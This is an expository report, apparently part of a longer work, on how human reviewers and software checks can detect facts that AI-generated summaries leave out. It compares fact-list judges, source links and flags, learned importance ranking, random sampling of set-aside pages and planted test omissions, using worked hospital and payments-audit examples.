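Keeping the digest out of the first step matters because a model that had seen the digest might list only the facts in it. Asking about each fact separately matters more than having the list. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but asked for one overall score, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact from a similar list raised it to 0.786, so the list accounted for about a third of the improvement.

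For the last step, flagging a note when any critical fact is absent works better than averaging the verdicts into a coverage score and flagging notes that score too low. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the first method detected 20.6% of the notes with an omission, and the averaged score detected 7.6%. Each consultation yielded about 38 facts, so one missing fact lowers the average by only about 2.6 percentage points. Clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission 92.9%, which is too close to separate them reliably. Flagging absent supporting facts as well as critical ones raised detection to 59.0% on the full benchmark, but it also flagged 35.7% of the clean notes.

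### What the two working versions catch

The fact-list check has two working versions. One is the five-step pipeline, and the other is the prompt that the search program wrote, which asks a model to list the facts and check them in a single answer. Each detection rate below is the share of notes with an omission that the check detected. The bottom three rows apply these rates to 1,000 notes, 154 of which have an omission. That is roughly the share the team found in its audit of commercial scribes.

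| | Five-step pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Detection rate for critical omissions | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact, its grade and a quotation from the transcript | A score below 10 |
| Correct flags in 1,000 notes | 38 | 57 |
| False flags in 1,000 notes | 23 | 52 |
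| Notes with an omission left unflagged | 116 | 97 |

The single prompt finds more omissions and costs less, but nearly half of its flags in this example are false, and a reviewer who receives only a score has to search the whole source to check them. If a flag identifies the 310 accounts, the reviewer can check it in a minute.

With either method, a note that passes is only slightly less likely to have an omission than one that nobody checked. The pipeline would leave 939 of the 1,000 notes unflagged, and 116 of those, or 12.4%, would still have an omission, compared with 15.4% of all the notes before the check. An agency could use the flags to find some errors, but it shouldn't assume that an unflagged note is complete.

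Performance changed considerably on notes that the commercial scribes had written. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 87 notes in which their earlier audit had verified an omission and 174 in which it had verified no failure. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed, but thresholds set on the benchmark clearly don't transfer to real notes. After the team reset the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, it detected 32.2% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A regulator would also have to set the threshold on its own digests.

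The grades are imperfect too. A physician on the team reviewed ten of the facts that had triggered the pipeline's flags and at first agreed that only one was critical, but raised that to six after seeing more context. The physician considered all ten clinically important.

A fact-list check also needs a separate check for false statements, because inventing a fact does not reduce coverage. The pipeline's coverage score reached only 0.661 on false statements, well below every ordinary judge in the comparison. The single prompt scored 0.978.

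### Whether the benchmark favours the method

Fox and colleagues made the benchmark by listing the facts in a transcript and removing one. The pipeline also lists the facts in a transcript and looks for a missing one, partly with the same models. Its success might therefore come from this resemblance and be weak evidence that it can find omissions in general.

The team offers three replies. A separately written fact-list method, which used different prompts and a different model to extract the facts, scored 0.801 on the same pairs, at the top of the pipeline's range of 0.771 to 0.801. The extraction procedure recovered 99.4% of the facts that human authors had listed before the pipeline existed. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline on all ten.

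These replies show that the result doesn't depend on one set of prompts or models. They don't fully answer the objection, since the alternative method also lists facts first and the physician was an author of the study. The real notes give better evidence, because nobody had planted the gaps in them. Of the 87 notes with a verified omission, the pipeline flagged 45, and in 34 of those a flag named the same fact as the audit, although software made that match by comparing words. The same team ran the audit, so the method still needs a test in which outside clinicians decide what is missing.

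### A fact that survives under another heading

Neither version can detect an omission when the note states the same fact somewhere else. The team tested both versions on 57 cases where the main statement was missing but a restatement remained. The pipeline flagged none, and the single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean notes.

A reader can miss a fact that is still in the note if it appears under a different heading, as the surviving statement did in 55 of 61 cases across the whole benchmark. Suppose a longer digest of the payments memo mentions the 310 accounts in its background section but leaves them out of "Outstanding actions". The digest correctly passes the fact-list check, which tests whether it contains the fact, but an official who turns straight to the outstanding actions will still miss it.

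How much this matters depends on how people read the digest. Someone who reads both pages will probably find the fact, but a long compliance report may go to several teams that each read only one section. Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section but have not tested this. The check would require a list of each fact and the section it belongs in.

### Testing a fact by changing the source

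Karkehabadi and colleagues have a different way of testing whether a summary contains a fact. They change the fact in the source and measure how much less likely the unchanged summary becomes. For the payments memo, one could change "310 accounts" to "190 accounts". A language model can assign a probability to each word of a fixed text, and the method compares the averages:

**change = average log-probability of the summary given the original source − average log-probability given the altered source**

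The alteration makes the summary's wording much less likely if the summary mentions the 310 accounts, but should barely change that likelihood if the summary leaves them out. Averaging over several alterations makes the result depend less on the choice of replacement.

On 80 pairs of summaries from a public collection of meeting transcripts, this method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four models. The score is the probability that the method rates a random summary with the omission as more suspicious than a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best text-only comparison method scored 0.640.

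Much of the signal comes from wording, however. Rephrasing the fact in the source without changing its meaning also altered the summary's probability. In a version with one alteration per fact, subtracting this effect lowered scores to between 0.591 and 0.624. The method also needs access to a model's word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. The tests used only 3,500 characters of each source. Most importantly, someone has to choose the fact to test, so the method could replace the third step of the fact-list check but not the first two.

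### Learning from past summaries which facts matter

Those first two steps become much harder as the source grows. Suppose a consultation has ten critical facts and the check wrongly flags 2.7% of complete notes. If errors on different facts are independent, the error rate is about 0.27% per fact. For a supplier's file with 200 critical facts, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.9973²⁰⁰, or about 42%. The model also has to find those 200 facts in 3,000 pages, which is close to the original task of summarising the file.

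To judge importance, Lin and Welch used summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. Their system, OmitEHR, used the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, which contained 2.9 million sentences. A language model labelled each sentence by whether the clinician's summary reflected its content. Lin and Welch then trained a smaller model on those labels to estimate which sentences in a new record a clinician would have included.

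To check an AI summary, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in the record and keeps the top 100. A language model then tests whether the summary covers each one, and OmitEHR reports any that are missing. The number of tests stays at 100 however long the record is, so checking a summary cost between $0.03 and $0.13, about a sixth of what it cost to have a language model rate every sentence.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked gaps in each of 25 AI summaries. With the system that learned from past practice, at least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.84. With a system in which a language model judged importance, those averages were 3.32 and 0.68. Learning from past practice therefore seems to produce a better list of omissions than asking a model what matters, at least at the single hospital in the study.

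These numbers measure how many reported gaps were real, but not how many omissions the system missed. To measure that, clinicians would have had to read entire records of about 580 sentences each. The system may well have missed many, because the top 100 sentences contained on average only 52% of those labeled as worth including, and the rest never reached the coverage test.

A regulator with years of staff briefings on similar files could train the same kind of system, but the system would learn the staff's blind spots along with their judgement. If past briefings seldom mentioned updates that restored a disabled module, the system would rank such an update low, and the 9 May record might never reach the top 100. An evaluator of a new kind of AI may have no relevant briefings to train such a system on.

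## Showing reviewers the source passages a summary may have dropped

Even when software lists likely omissions, someone still has to compare the list with the source. Kahl and colleagues found that physicians complained mostly about missing information, and concluded that doctors may need access to the source data to verify AI summaries. Designers have provided this access with source links and source flags. A link takes the reader from a statement in the summary to the passage that supports it. A flag marks a source passage that software judges important and probably missing from the summary.

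### What links help readers find

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes a typical system for linking summaries to their sources. A model writes a summary, splits it into claims and matches each claim to a passage in the source. When the reader points at a claim, the system highlights the matching passage. Twenty people answered questions about short medical notes with and without these links. When GPT-4 had put a false or unsupported statement in the summary, they answered 70% of questions correctly with links and 12.5% without, and the average time fell from 2.9 minutes to 1.8 with links. When experts had already verified the summary, accuracy rose from 75% to 90% with links, but that difference could be due to chance.

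Links also affect how much people trust a claim. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two online experiments with 90 people each, using a chatbot that analyses website visits. People who could open the steps behind a figure rated correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation. This effect is useful for individual claims, but it also fits the concern that working links could make officials overconfident in an accurate but incomplete digest. The experiments did not measure how complete people thought the answers were.

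Links to sources can reveal what a summary left out near a passage it cites, but not what it left out elsewhere. Suppose the 94% match in the hospital digest links to the March test report, where the next sentence gives the 71% match for children under five. A reader who opens the link may see both. The update of 9 May is in a separate change log, and the digest has no link to it because it doesn't mention the update. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same limit in legal work. A lawyer can look up every case that an AI-drafted filing cites, but must redo the research to find a controlling case that the draft omits.

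Readers without a useful link to the source tend to search by keyword, as the eight participants in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) often did when the software gave them poor supporting passages or none. Keyword search can help readers check a doubtful claim, but it can't help them find an omission.

### How people use linked summaries

In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. They alternated between using the record alone and using it with a GPT-4o summary that ended with the types and dates of its source notes. They answered 86.7% of questions correctly with the summary and 88.1% without it, and took 9.5 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.3 without it. Neither difference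 was statistically significant.

When they had a summary, the physicians relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. That share fell to 27.6% for the question about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drugs. Verma and colleagues suggest that it is easier to confirm that a fact is in a summary than to trust that a fact missing from the summary is also missing from the record. The physicians were right to be cautious, but they knew what to look for from the questionnaire. An official who reads the hospital digest has no such prompt to check whether a module came back without a test. The study did not measure whether the physicians noticed omissions.

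People may not open the links at all. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. On every chatbot, the students pointed at or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references, yet they mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The study is weak evidence about regulators because the sample was small and the students had nothing at stake, although they had been asked to check accuracy.

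Clinicians seem to like easy-to-use links to source passages. In Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, 46 clinicians and medical students rated a design with such links 86 out of 100 on average for usability. The study did not test whether participants caught errors of any kind, and at least one author is affiliated with a company, Abstractive Health.

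### From links to flags

*Traceable Text* can also highlight every source passage that links to the summary when the reader holds down a key. The summary probably leaves out the passages that aren't highlighted. The designers hid this view by default to avoid overwhelming readers, and did not test it on omissions. It might work well for a 300-word note. But if a two-page digest contains thirty statements and each links to one page, at least 2,970 of the 3,000 pages in the hospital file will have no highlights, and the official needs to know which of those pages matter.

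*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for flagging important source passages that a summary may have dropped. The system splits the source into sentences, and a small model, GPT-5-mini, rates each one five times for importance and five times for absence from the summary. For importance, an essential sentence scores 1, a relevant one 0.5 and an irrelevant one 0. For absence, a sentence scores 1 if the summary omits it, 0.5 if the summary covers part of it and 0 if the summary covers it fully. The system averages each set of ratings and flags the sentence if both averages reach their thresholds.

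The audit memo about the payments firm shows how the thresholds work. According to its digest, 194 checks were complete, and one reseller, since suspended, was responsible for all six failures. The scores below are invented.

| Sentence in the memo | Importance | Absence | Flag at 0.6 and 0.5? | Flag at 0.3 and 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm opened 8,400 accounts | 0.5 | 0.0 | No | No |
| 194 of 200 sampled accounts had complete checks | 1.0 | 0.0 | No | No |
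| All six failures came from Calder | 0.9 | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| The firm suspended Calder on 3 July | 0.8 | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| The firm has not rechecked Calder's other 310 accounts | 1.0 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The next audit is due in March | 0.5 | 1.0 | No | Yes |

With the stricter thresholds, CARE would flag the 310 accounts but not the audit date. With the looser ones it would flag both, along with two sentences that the digest mostly covers.

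### How calibration limits the share of omissions left unflagged

To choose the thresholds, Bedi and colleagues use a set of sample documents for which people have already written summaries. A stronger model, GPT-5, labels every sentence in these documents as important or not, using the human summary as a guide, and as covered or not by the AI summary. An important sentence that the AI summary doesn't cover counts as a true omission. The loss for each document is then:

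**loss = true omissions without a flag ÷ all true omissions**

If a document has no true omissions, its loss is zero. If the true omissions in the payments memo are the 310 accounts and the audit date, the stricter thresholds give a loss of 1 ÷ 2, or 50%, and the looser ones give zero.

CARE limits the average loss across documents, which is not the same as the share of all omissions that go unflagged. Take four invented documents:

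| Document | True omissions | Without a flag | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| B | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The average loss is 45% ÷ 4, or about 11%, which is within the 15% limit that Bedi and colleagues used in their main tests. But three of the 15 omissions, or 20%, have no flag. The average is lower because a document without omissions counts as a complete success and each document has equal weight, however many omissions it contains.

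A low average loss on a few documents could also be luck, so CARE tests 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the loosest. For each pair, it calculates how likely such a low loss would be if the true average were above 15%. A pair passes if that probability is at most 5%. CARE stops at the first pair that fails, then uses the passing pair that produces the fewest flags. This gives at least 95% confidence that the average loss on new documents of the same kind will be no more than 15%.

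Four documents are too few to provide that confidence. Even if CARE flags every omission in *n* sample documents, the calculated probability is at least 0.85ⁿ, which is 5.4% for 18 documents and 4.6% for 19. So with fewer than 19, CARE flags the whole source. With 50 to 100, the number of flags falls close to what Bedi and colleagues got with their full samples.

An agency that finds there are too many flags can't simply filter them afterwards. When the researchers calibrated only the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated test for absence from the summary, the average loss rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, depending on the type of document.

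The guarantee also depends on who decides what is important. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians label 15 doctor–patient conversations and recalculated the loss. It was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0%, above the limit, by the other's. The loss also gives every omission the same weight, however serious.

### How much text the flags cover

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on five kinds of document, mostly with summaries from LLaMA 3.3 70B. Average loss on new documents stayed between 2.0% and 10.4%, well within the limit, but the amount of flagged text varied widely.

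| Source | Average sentences | Times longer than its summary | Important sentences omitted | Source sentences flagged | Documents with an unflagged omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology findings | 8 | 1.6 | 9.3% | 26% | 3% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 1.8 | 11.4% | 29% | 12% |
| Records of a hospital stay | 115 | 6.7 | 48.6% | 62% | 63% |
| All notes from an admission | 359 | 10.0 | 61.0% | 66% | 94% |
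| Research articles | 169 | 12.9 | 43.5% | 72% | 56% |

The paper gives the omission rates "per sentence", but they appear to be shares of the important sentences. In 16 records of hospital stays that clinicians also checked, GPT-5 labelled 574 sentences as important and 279 of those, or 48.6%, as omitted.

Summaries omitted far more when they condensed the source heavily, partly because they had too little room. Those 16 records had about 36 important sentences each, while a typical summary of a hospital stay had about 17 sentences. A summariser can combine facts, but it would struggle to fit in everything labelled important. Using a better model made little difference, and CARE still flagged 58% of the sentences in these records when GPT-5 wrote the summaries. An agency might reduce omissions more by allowing longer summaries than by using a better model.

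The flags save less reading than they appear to in the table, because the reviewer also has to read the summary. Across all five kinds of document, the summary and the flagged sentences together contain 76% to 89% as many sentences as the source, so an overseer might as well read the original when the document is short.

If CARE flagged 62% to 72% of the text in a thousand-page file, the official would have the equivalent of 620 to 720 pages to read, which would take more than 20 hours at two minutes a page. Nobody has tested CARE on files of this size. The flagged share could be lower if most pages are routine, or it could be higher because a two-page digest condenses the file much more than any summary in the study did.

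In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views* (Emén, Torsvik and colleagues, 2026), 29 physicians reviewed three patient records of 997, 1,863 and 3,050 pages, using a tool whose summaries linked to the original notes. A physician had written most of the summaries. On average, a review took 24 minutes, and the physician opened 8.3 notes and 2.9 links. The study did not measure what the physicians missed, but it shows that readers are likely to open little of the source text, even with a convenient tool.

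In the notes from whole admissions, about 19% of the sentences CARE flagged repeated something it had already flagged, so grouping the repeats would cut the flagged share from 66% to about 53%. Accepting more unflagged omissions would also reduce the flagged text, but not enough. CARE still flagged 42% of the sentences in these notes when its thresholds let the average loss rise to 27.4%.

OmitEHR, the system by Lin and Welch, checks a fixed number of sentences, which keeps the reviewer's work manageable but can miss many omissions, while CARE limits the omissions it leaves unflagged and lets the amount of reading grow. An official with two days for 3,000 pages has to limit the reading, so they can't also have CARE's guarantee unless the software gets much better at telling important omissions from harmless ones.

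### What three clinicians found with the flags

Bedi and colleagues also tested the flags on people. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 documents from doctor–patient conversations and hospital stays. They saw CARE's flags in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random. In every review, they read the source and the summary, marked important source sentences missing from the summary, and edited the summary.

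| Share of true omissions | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Marked by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |

The rise to 79.0% is the paper's main result, but that figure includes every omission CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own detection rate rose by only 9.9 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.08). It also differed much more between clinicians than it did with and without flags. Without flags, the three clinicians marked 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions, and with flags they marked 71%, 76% and 33%.

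CARE's flags covered 56.7% of the true omissions, and the clinicians marked about two-thirds of these themselves. They may have passed over the rest partly because most flags were false alarms by GPT-5's labels. A review had about 25 flags, and only 17.7% matched a true omission. But only 15.2% of the clinicians' own marks did, so they may have disagreed with GPT-5 about what was important.

The study gives no evidence that flags lead to more complete documents. In a GPT-5 recheck of 70 finished summaries, editing had lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen flags. Flags could still help overseers, since an official could act on a flagged passage without correcting the digest.

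Reviews took 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without them. This result probably won't carry over to long files, because the clinicians read the source in both conditions. An official who would otherwise read only a summary would have more to read with each flag.

The study used flags from an earlier version of CARE, which covered fewer omissions than the versions in the table of document types. Newer flags might therefore help more, but they could also cover more text.

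### Whether readers stop looking where nothing is flagged

Overseers could become less thorough with flags if they treat unflagged text as safe. The clinicians in the CARE study showed no sign of this. CARE missed 43.3% of the true omissions, and the clinicians found about half of those (22.3 of the 43.3 percentage points), close to the 50.4% of all omissions they had found without flags. CARE also flagged statements in the summary that the source didn't support. The clinicians corrected unsupported statements about as often when CARE had missed them (58%) as when it had flagged them (51%).

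This evidence is reassuring but limited. The unflagged omissions may have been easier or harder to find than the others. The three clinicians were also helping to evaluate the system, had short documents to read and knew they were looking for omissions. By contrast, in the mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers who used software did worse on cancers it had left unmarked than a separate group who read without it.

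The danger is probably greater with long files. A clinician can read all 52 sentences of a conversation and notice an unflagged omission, but an official with a thousand pages may use the flags to decide which pages to open. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that links could similarly discourage people from reading the whole source, although they did not test this.

An agency can guard against errors the AI misses by keeping some ordinary reviews alongside reviews of flagged cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews with and without this safeguard for a US food-assistance programme, using AI to flag possible payment errors. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also carried out ordinary reviews. Even when the AI flagged every error it could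 detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases.

In the simulation, a mediocre detector with ordinary review did better than a perfect detector without it. This is because the AI could not detect some types of error however well it performed, and only ordinary review could find them. The simulation used assumed error rates rather than data from real caseworkers, but the same reasoning applies to summaries. If CARE's model doesn't identify "PU5 re-enabled, regression suite skipped" as important, it won't flag the passage, and officials can find it only by reading some of the unflagged text, such as a random sample.

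## Reading first, sampling the unread material and planting known omissions

Model judges and source flags can reveal an omission only if software identifies the missing passage as important. Three other methods don't depend on this. Reviewers can decide what a digest should contain before opening it. They can read a random sample of the pages the software set aside. Their agency can also test them with digests that have known gaps.

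### Deciding what the digest should contain

The official in the hospital case could start by spending half an hour listing what any good digest of the file must report. The wording of each item affects which omissions the official notices. "Changes since the March trial" would look covered, because the digest mentions that the supplier switched off the under-fives module in April. If the item were instead "Current state of each module, with the date of its last test", the official would see that the digest gives no test date for that module, and looking for one could lead to the update of 9 May.

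In the fact-list check, a model draws up the list from the source. The official's own list contains only what they already expect. To learn about surprises, they would also have to read part of the file before the digest, which would take an hour for thirty pages.

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of advice. Medicine and aviation used such steps first, as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions, withholding the AI's recommendation, or making people commit to a judgement before they see it, reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. However, people often find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

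But *AI Watchdog* also cites a test in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

These experiments tested wrong advice, not omissions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that studies of overreliance have mostly used multiple-choice decisions with a correct answer. Someone who commits to B and then sees the AI choose A faces an obvious conflict. An official who writes a list before reading the AI's digest sees a conflict only if the missing fact is on the list, so committing first may help less with omissions.

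Some indirect evidence supports reading the sources before the digest. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 289 people made numerical estimates after seeing background information and an anchor, a number that tends to pull estimates towards it. When the anchor came first, estimates were on average 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value. When the background came first, they were 68% of the way. But the anchor was a single number rather than a digest, and the paper's reported effect size of 0.52 doesn't match its averages, which imply about 0.8.

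Reading also gives people the knowledge they need to notice gaps. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) had a language model review research on food systems from a pool of 280 papers. The model's selection of papers overlapped with the researchers' by only 20%. Its review of its own selection was mainstream and politically neutral, while its review of theirs was critical and attentive to power. They concluded that better prompts could fix most of the problems they saw, but only if the user already knew the field well enough to spot them. They recommend skim-reading the papers and reading the central ones in full, which uses up much of the time the model saves. The study compared only a few reviews on one topic and did not count how many omissions readers caught.

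An agency might try to give the sceptical first reading to a second model instead. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested language models that audit code using notes from another program. False assurances that a safety check existed lowered the models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. Instructions to be more careful did not reliably help. When the notes contained false assurances, verifying each note in a separate step raised accuracy by 12 points for one model and by a smaller, statistically insignificant amount for another. The digest's statement that the supplier switched off the module is a similar assurance, true but out of date.

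### Two independent readers

In double reading, two people read the same material separately, record what matters and then compare their records. They don't discuss the material until both have finished, because one reader's view may influence the other's. In *Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (Shafqat, Patterson and Liss, 2026), two experts independently decided whether each of 244 documents was relevant to a review of AI and work. They agreed on 92.2%, with a kappa of 0.80. Comparing their decisions identified the other 19 or so documents, where a single reader might have wrongly dropped one.

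Lawyers disagree far more when they decide which documents are relevant to a lawsuit. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) analysed a review of 45,004 documents about the opioid industry. Junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that an expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior lawyers had accepted. A second reader would find many extra documents here, but the two would also have to agree on what counts as relevant.

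Comparing two lists also gives a rough estimate of what both readers missed. Suppose one reader of the hospital file lists 30 important facts, the other lists 24, and 18 facts are on both lists. If they found facts independently, the estimated total is:

**30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40**

Together they listed 36 different facts, so about four are probably missing from both lists. If some facts are hard for everyone to find, the true number is higher, for the same reason that a positive covariance raises the number of facts that a summariser and checker both miss.

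Several reviewers can agree and still miss something. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four selection procedures using people and language models all rejected the same 209 of about 1,130 records. Another model, run later, kept 13 of these. The researchers reread the 13 and found that 11 were clearly irrelevant but two had deserved a full reading.

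Two full readings of the hospital file would take 200 hours. Two officials could instead each read the same 50 pages in less than two hours, but they would learn nothing about the other 2,950 pages unless they chose the 50 at random.

### Sampling the pages that the software set aside

When a company has to hand over documents in a lawsuit, software often selects the relevant ones from a large archive. Lawyers can check the selection by reading a random sample of the documents the software rejected. The share of rejected documents that are relevant is called elusion, and the check is called an elusion test. Researchers who write systematic reviews can check the studies they excluded in the same way.

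Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that a check has to look at the rejected material to put any useful limit on how much is missing. Two files could have identical selected pages, while every rejected page is irrelevant in one file and important in the other. Someone who reads only the selected pages can't tell which file they have.

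Checking a digest's citations doesn't reveal what it left out, either. *ARISMA* (Tourchi Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a guideline for systematic reviews that use AI, requires every sentence in the finished review to be traceable to verified data. This guards against unsupported claims, but a review could meet the requirement and still omit relevant findings. The guideline also has people check the studies that AI recommends excluding, at least until the AI has passed a pilot test.

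### How many pages to read

Suppose that a share *p* of the rejected pages contain an important fact that the digest lacks. A randomly chosen page is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* such pages are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of *p* with 95% confidence, the official needs enough clean pages to make this probability 5% or less:

**(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)**

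For a miss rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299.

| Miss rate to rule out | Pages to read, all clean | Time at two minutes a page |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 2 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 hours |

If one of the 299 pages turns out to contain a missing fact, the sample can rule out only miss rates above about 1.6%.

The software in the hospital case set aside 2,800 of the 3,000 pages. An official with two days could read 299 of them, but a miss rate just below 1% would still leave 27 important pages out of the digest. If the 200 selected pages include 40 important ones, the software might have found only about 60% of the important pages. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a similar warning about rare items. If 1% of all items are relevant and an audit shows that no more than 0.5% of all items are relevant ones that were missed, half of the relevant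 items could still be missing.

A higher miss rate can be less serious when the selected set is large. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader checked 122 of 591 excluded papers and found that seven, or 5.7%, belonged in the review. But the review kept 1,522 papers, and probably only about 21 more relevant ones remained among the exclusions nobody reread, so it kept an estimated 98.6% of the relevant papers. This estimate doesn't cover papers the search never found, just as a sample of the hospital file doesn't cover logs the supplier never sent.

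Very large archives need more caution. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) sampled 200 of 980,323 rejected records and found none that belonged in the study, but does not treat this as proof that omissions were negligible. By the formula above, 200 clean records rule out only miss rates above about 1.5%, so more than 14,000 relevant records could still have been missed.

The formula also assumes that the reader recognises every important page. A tired official might easily pass over "PU5 re-enabled, regression suite skipped". The junior lawyers accepted only 66% of the documents the expert considered relevant. If the reader recognises important pages at that rate, ruling out a 1% miss rate takes 453 clean pages instead of 299.

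An agency should set the summariser's prompt and the sampling rule before anyone reads the sample. If the sample reveals a gap and the team rewrites the prompt, the team needs a fresh sample to test the new version, because it has adjusted the prompt to fit the old pages.

### Why one catastrophic page can escape

The 9 May update is on one of the 2,800 pages that the software set aside. A random sample of 299 pages has a 10.7% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the official would have to read 2,660 pages, which would take 89 hours.

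More sophisticated sampling can't remove this difficulty. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that to rule out *m* missed items in a rejected pile of *N*, an auditor has to read a number of items roughly proportional to *N* ÷ *m*, even if the auditor chooses each item based on what the earlier ones contained. When *m* is one, the auditor has to read most of the pile.

This result applies when the auditor assumes nothing about where the missing items are. An official who knows that serious problems are often hidden in change records can do much better. If the file contains 60 pages of change records, the official can read them all in two hours, which is certain to cover the 9 May update, and then take a random sample of everything else. The software vulnerability review used a milder version of this approach, sampling at least two papers from each of its 41 exclusion categories so that it did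 not overlook the small ones.

### What a sample revealed about human review

In the opioid case, an expert read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, not just from the rejected part, and found 73 that were relevant. A generative AI tool had selected 87.7% of these. An older process, in which machine learning ranked the documents and junior lawyers made the final choice, had selected 64.4%.

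Cormack and Grossman argue that the lawyers' decisions caused most of generative AI's apparent advantage in these figures. Without those decisions, the older software's selection included 97.2% of the relevant documents. When they applied the lawyers' decisions to the generative tool's selection, the share fell to 59.5%. By the expert's standard, the lawyers left out more relevant documents than the software did. An agency that lets staff shorten AI digests before passing them on should also sample what the staff cut.

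This is direct evidence that sampling can measure real omissions, though they were whole documents missing from a selection, not facts missing from a summary. It also shows that a precise estimate takes a lot of reading. Reading 1,000 documents yielded only 73 relevant ones, so the 95% confidence interval for the generative tool ran from 77.9% to 94.2%.

### Threat image projection at airports

Sampling measures what the software omits, but an agency also needs to know how many omissions its reviewers catch. The reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to that number. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident even when they missed defects that caused no visible failure. In *Challenges of Human Oversight* (2025), Langer, Dachselt and colleagues list detection of erroneous AI outputs as one measure an organisation could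 use to evaluate its oversight.

Airports have for decades measured how well security screeners detect threats by showing them fake ones. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes the US Federal Aviation Administration's plan to test the method at airports in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila. The X-ray machine adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. Screeners who miss too many fake threats may have to retrain.

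There are good reasons to expect fake threats to improve detection, but the evidence that they do is weak. People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, and fake threats make targets more common. Fake threats also give screeners regular feedback, which they almost never get from real bombs. Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The share that screeners detected rose, but this could be due to experience, training, better recruitment or growing familiarity with the images. The study also had no comparison group that worked without fake threats.

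The evidence that the method measures detection is stronger. Screeners who found more fake threats were more likely to pass covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. But scores on the fake threats overstated how well screeners detected real items. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower share than for the fake threats.

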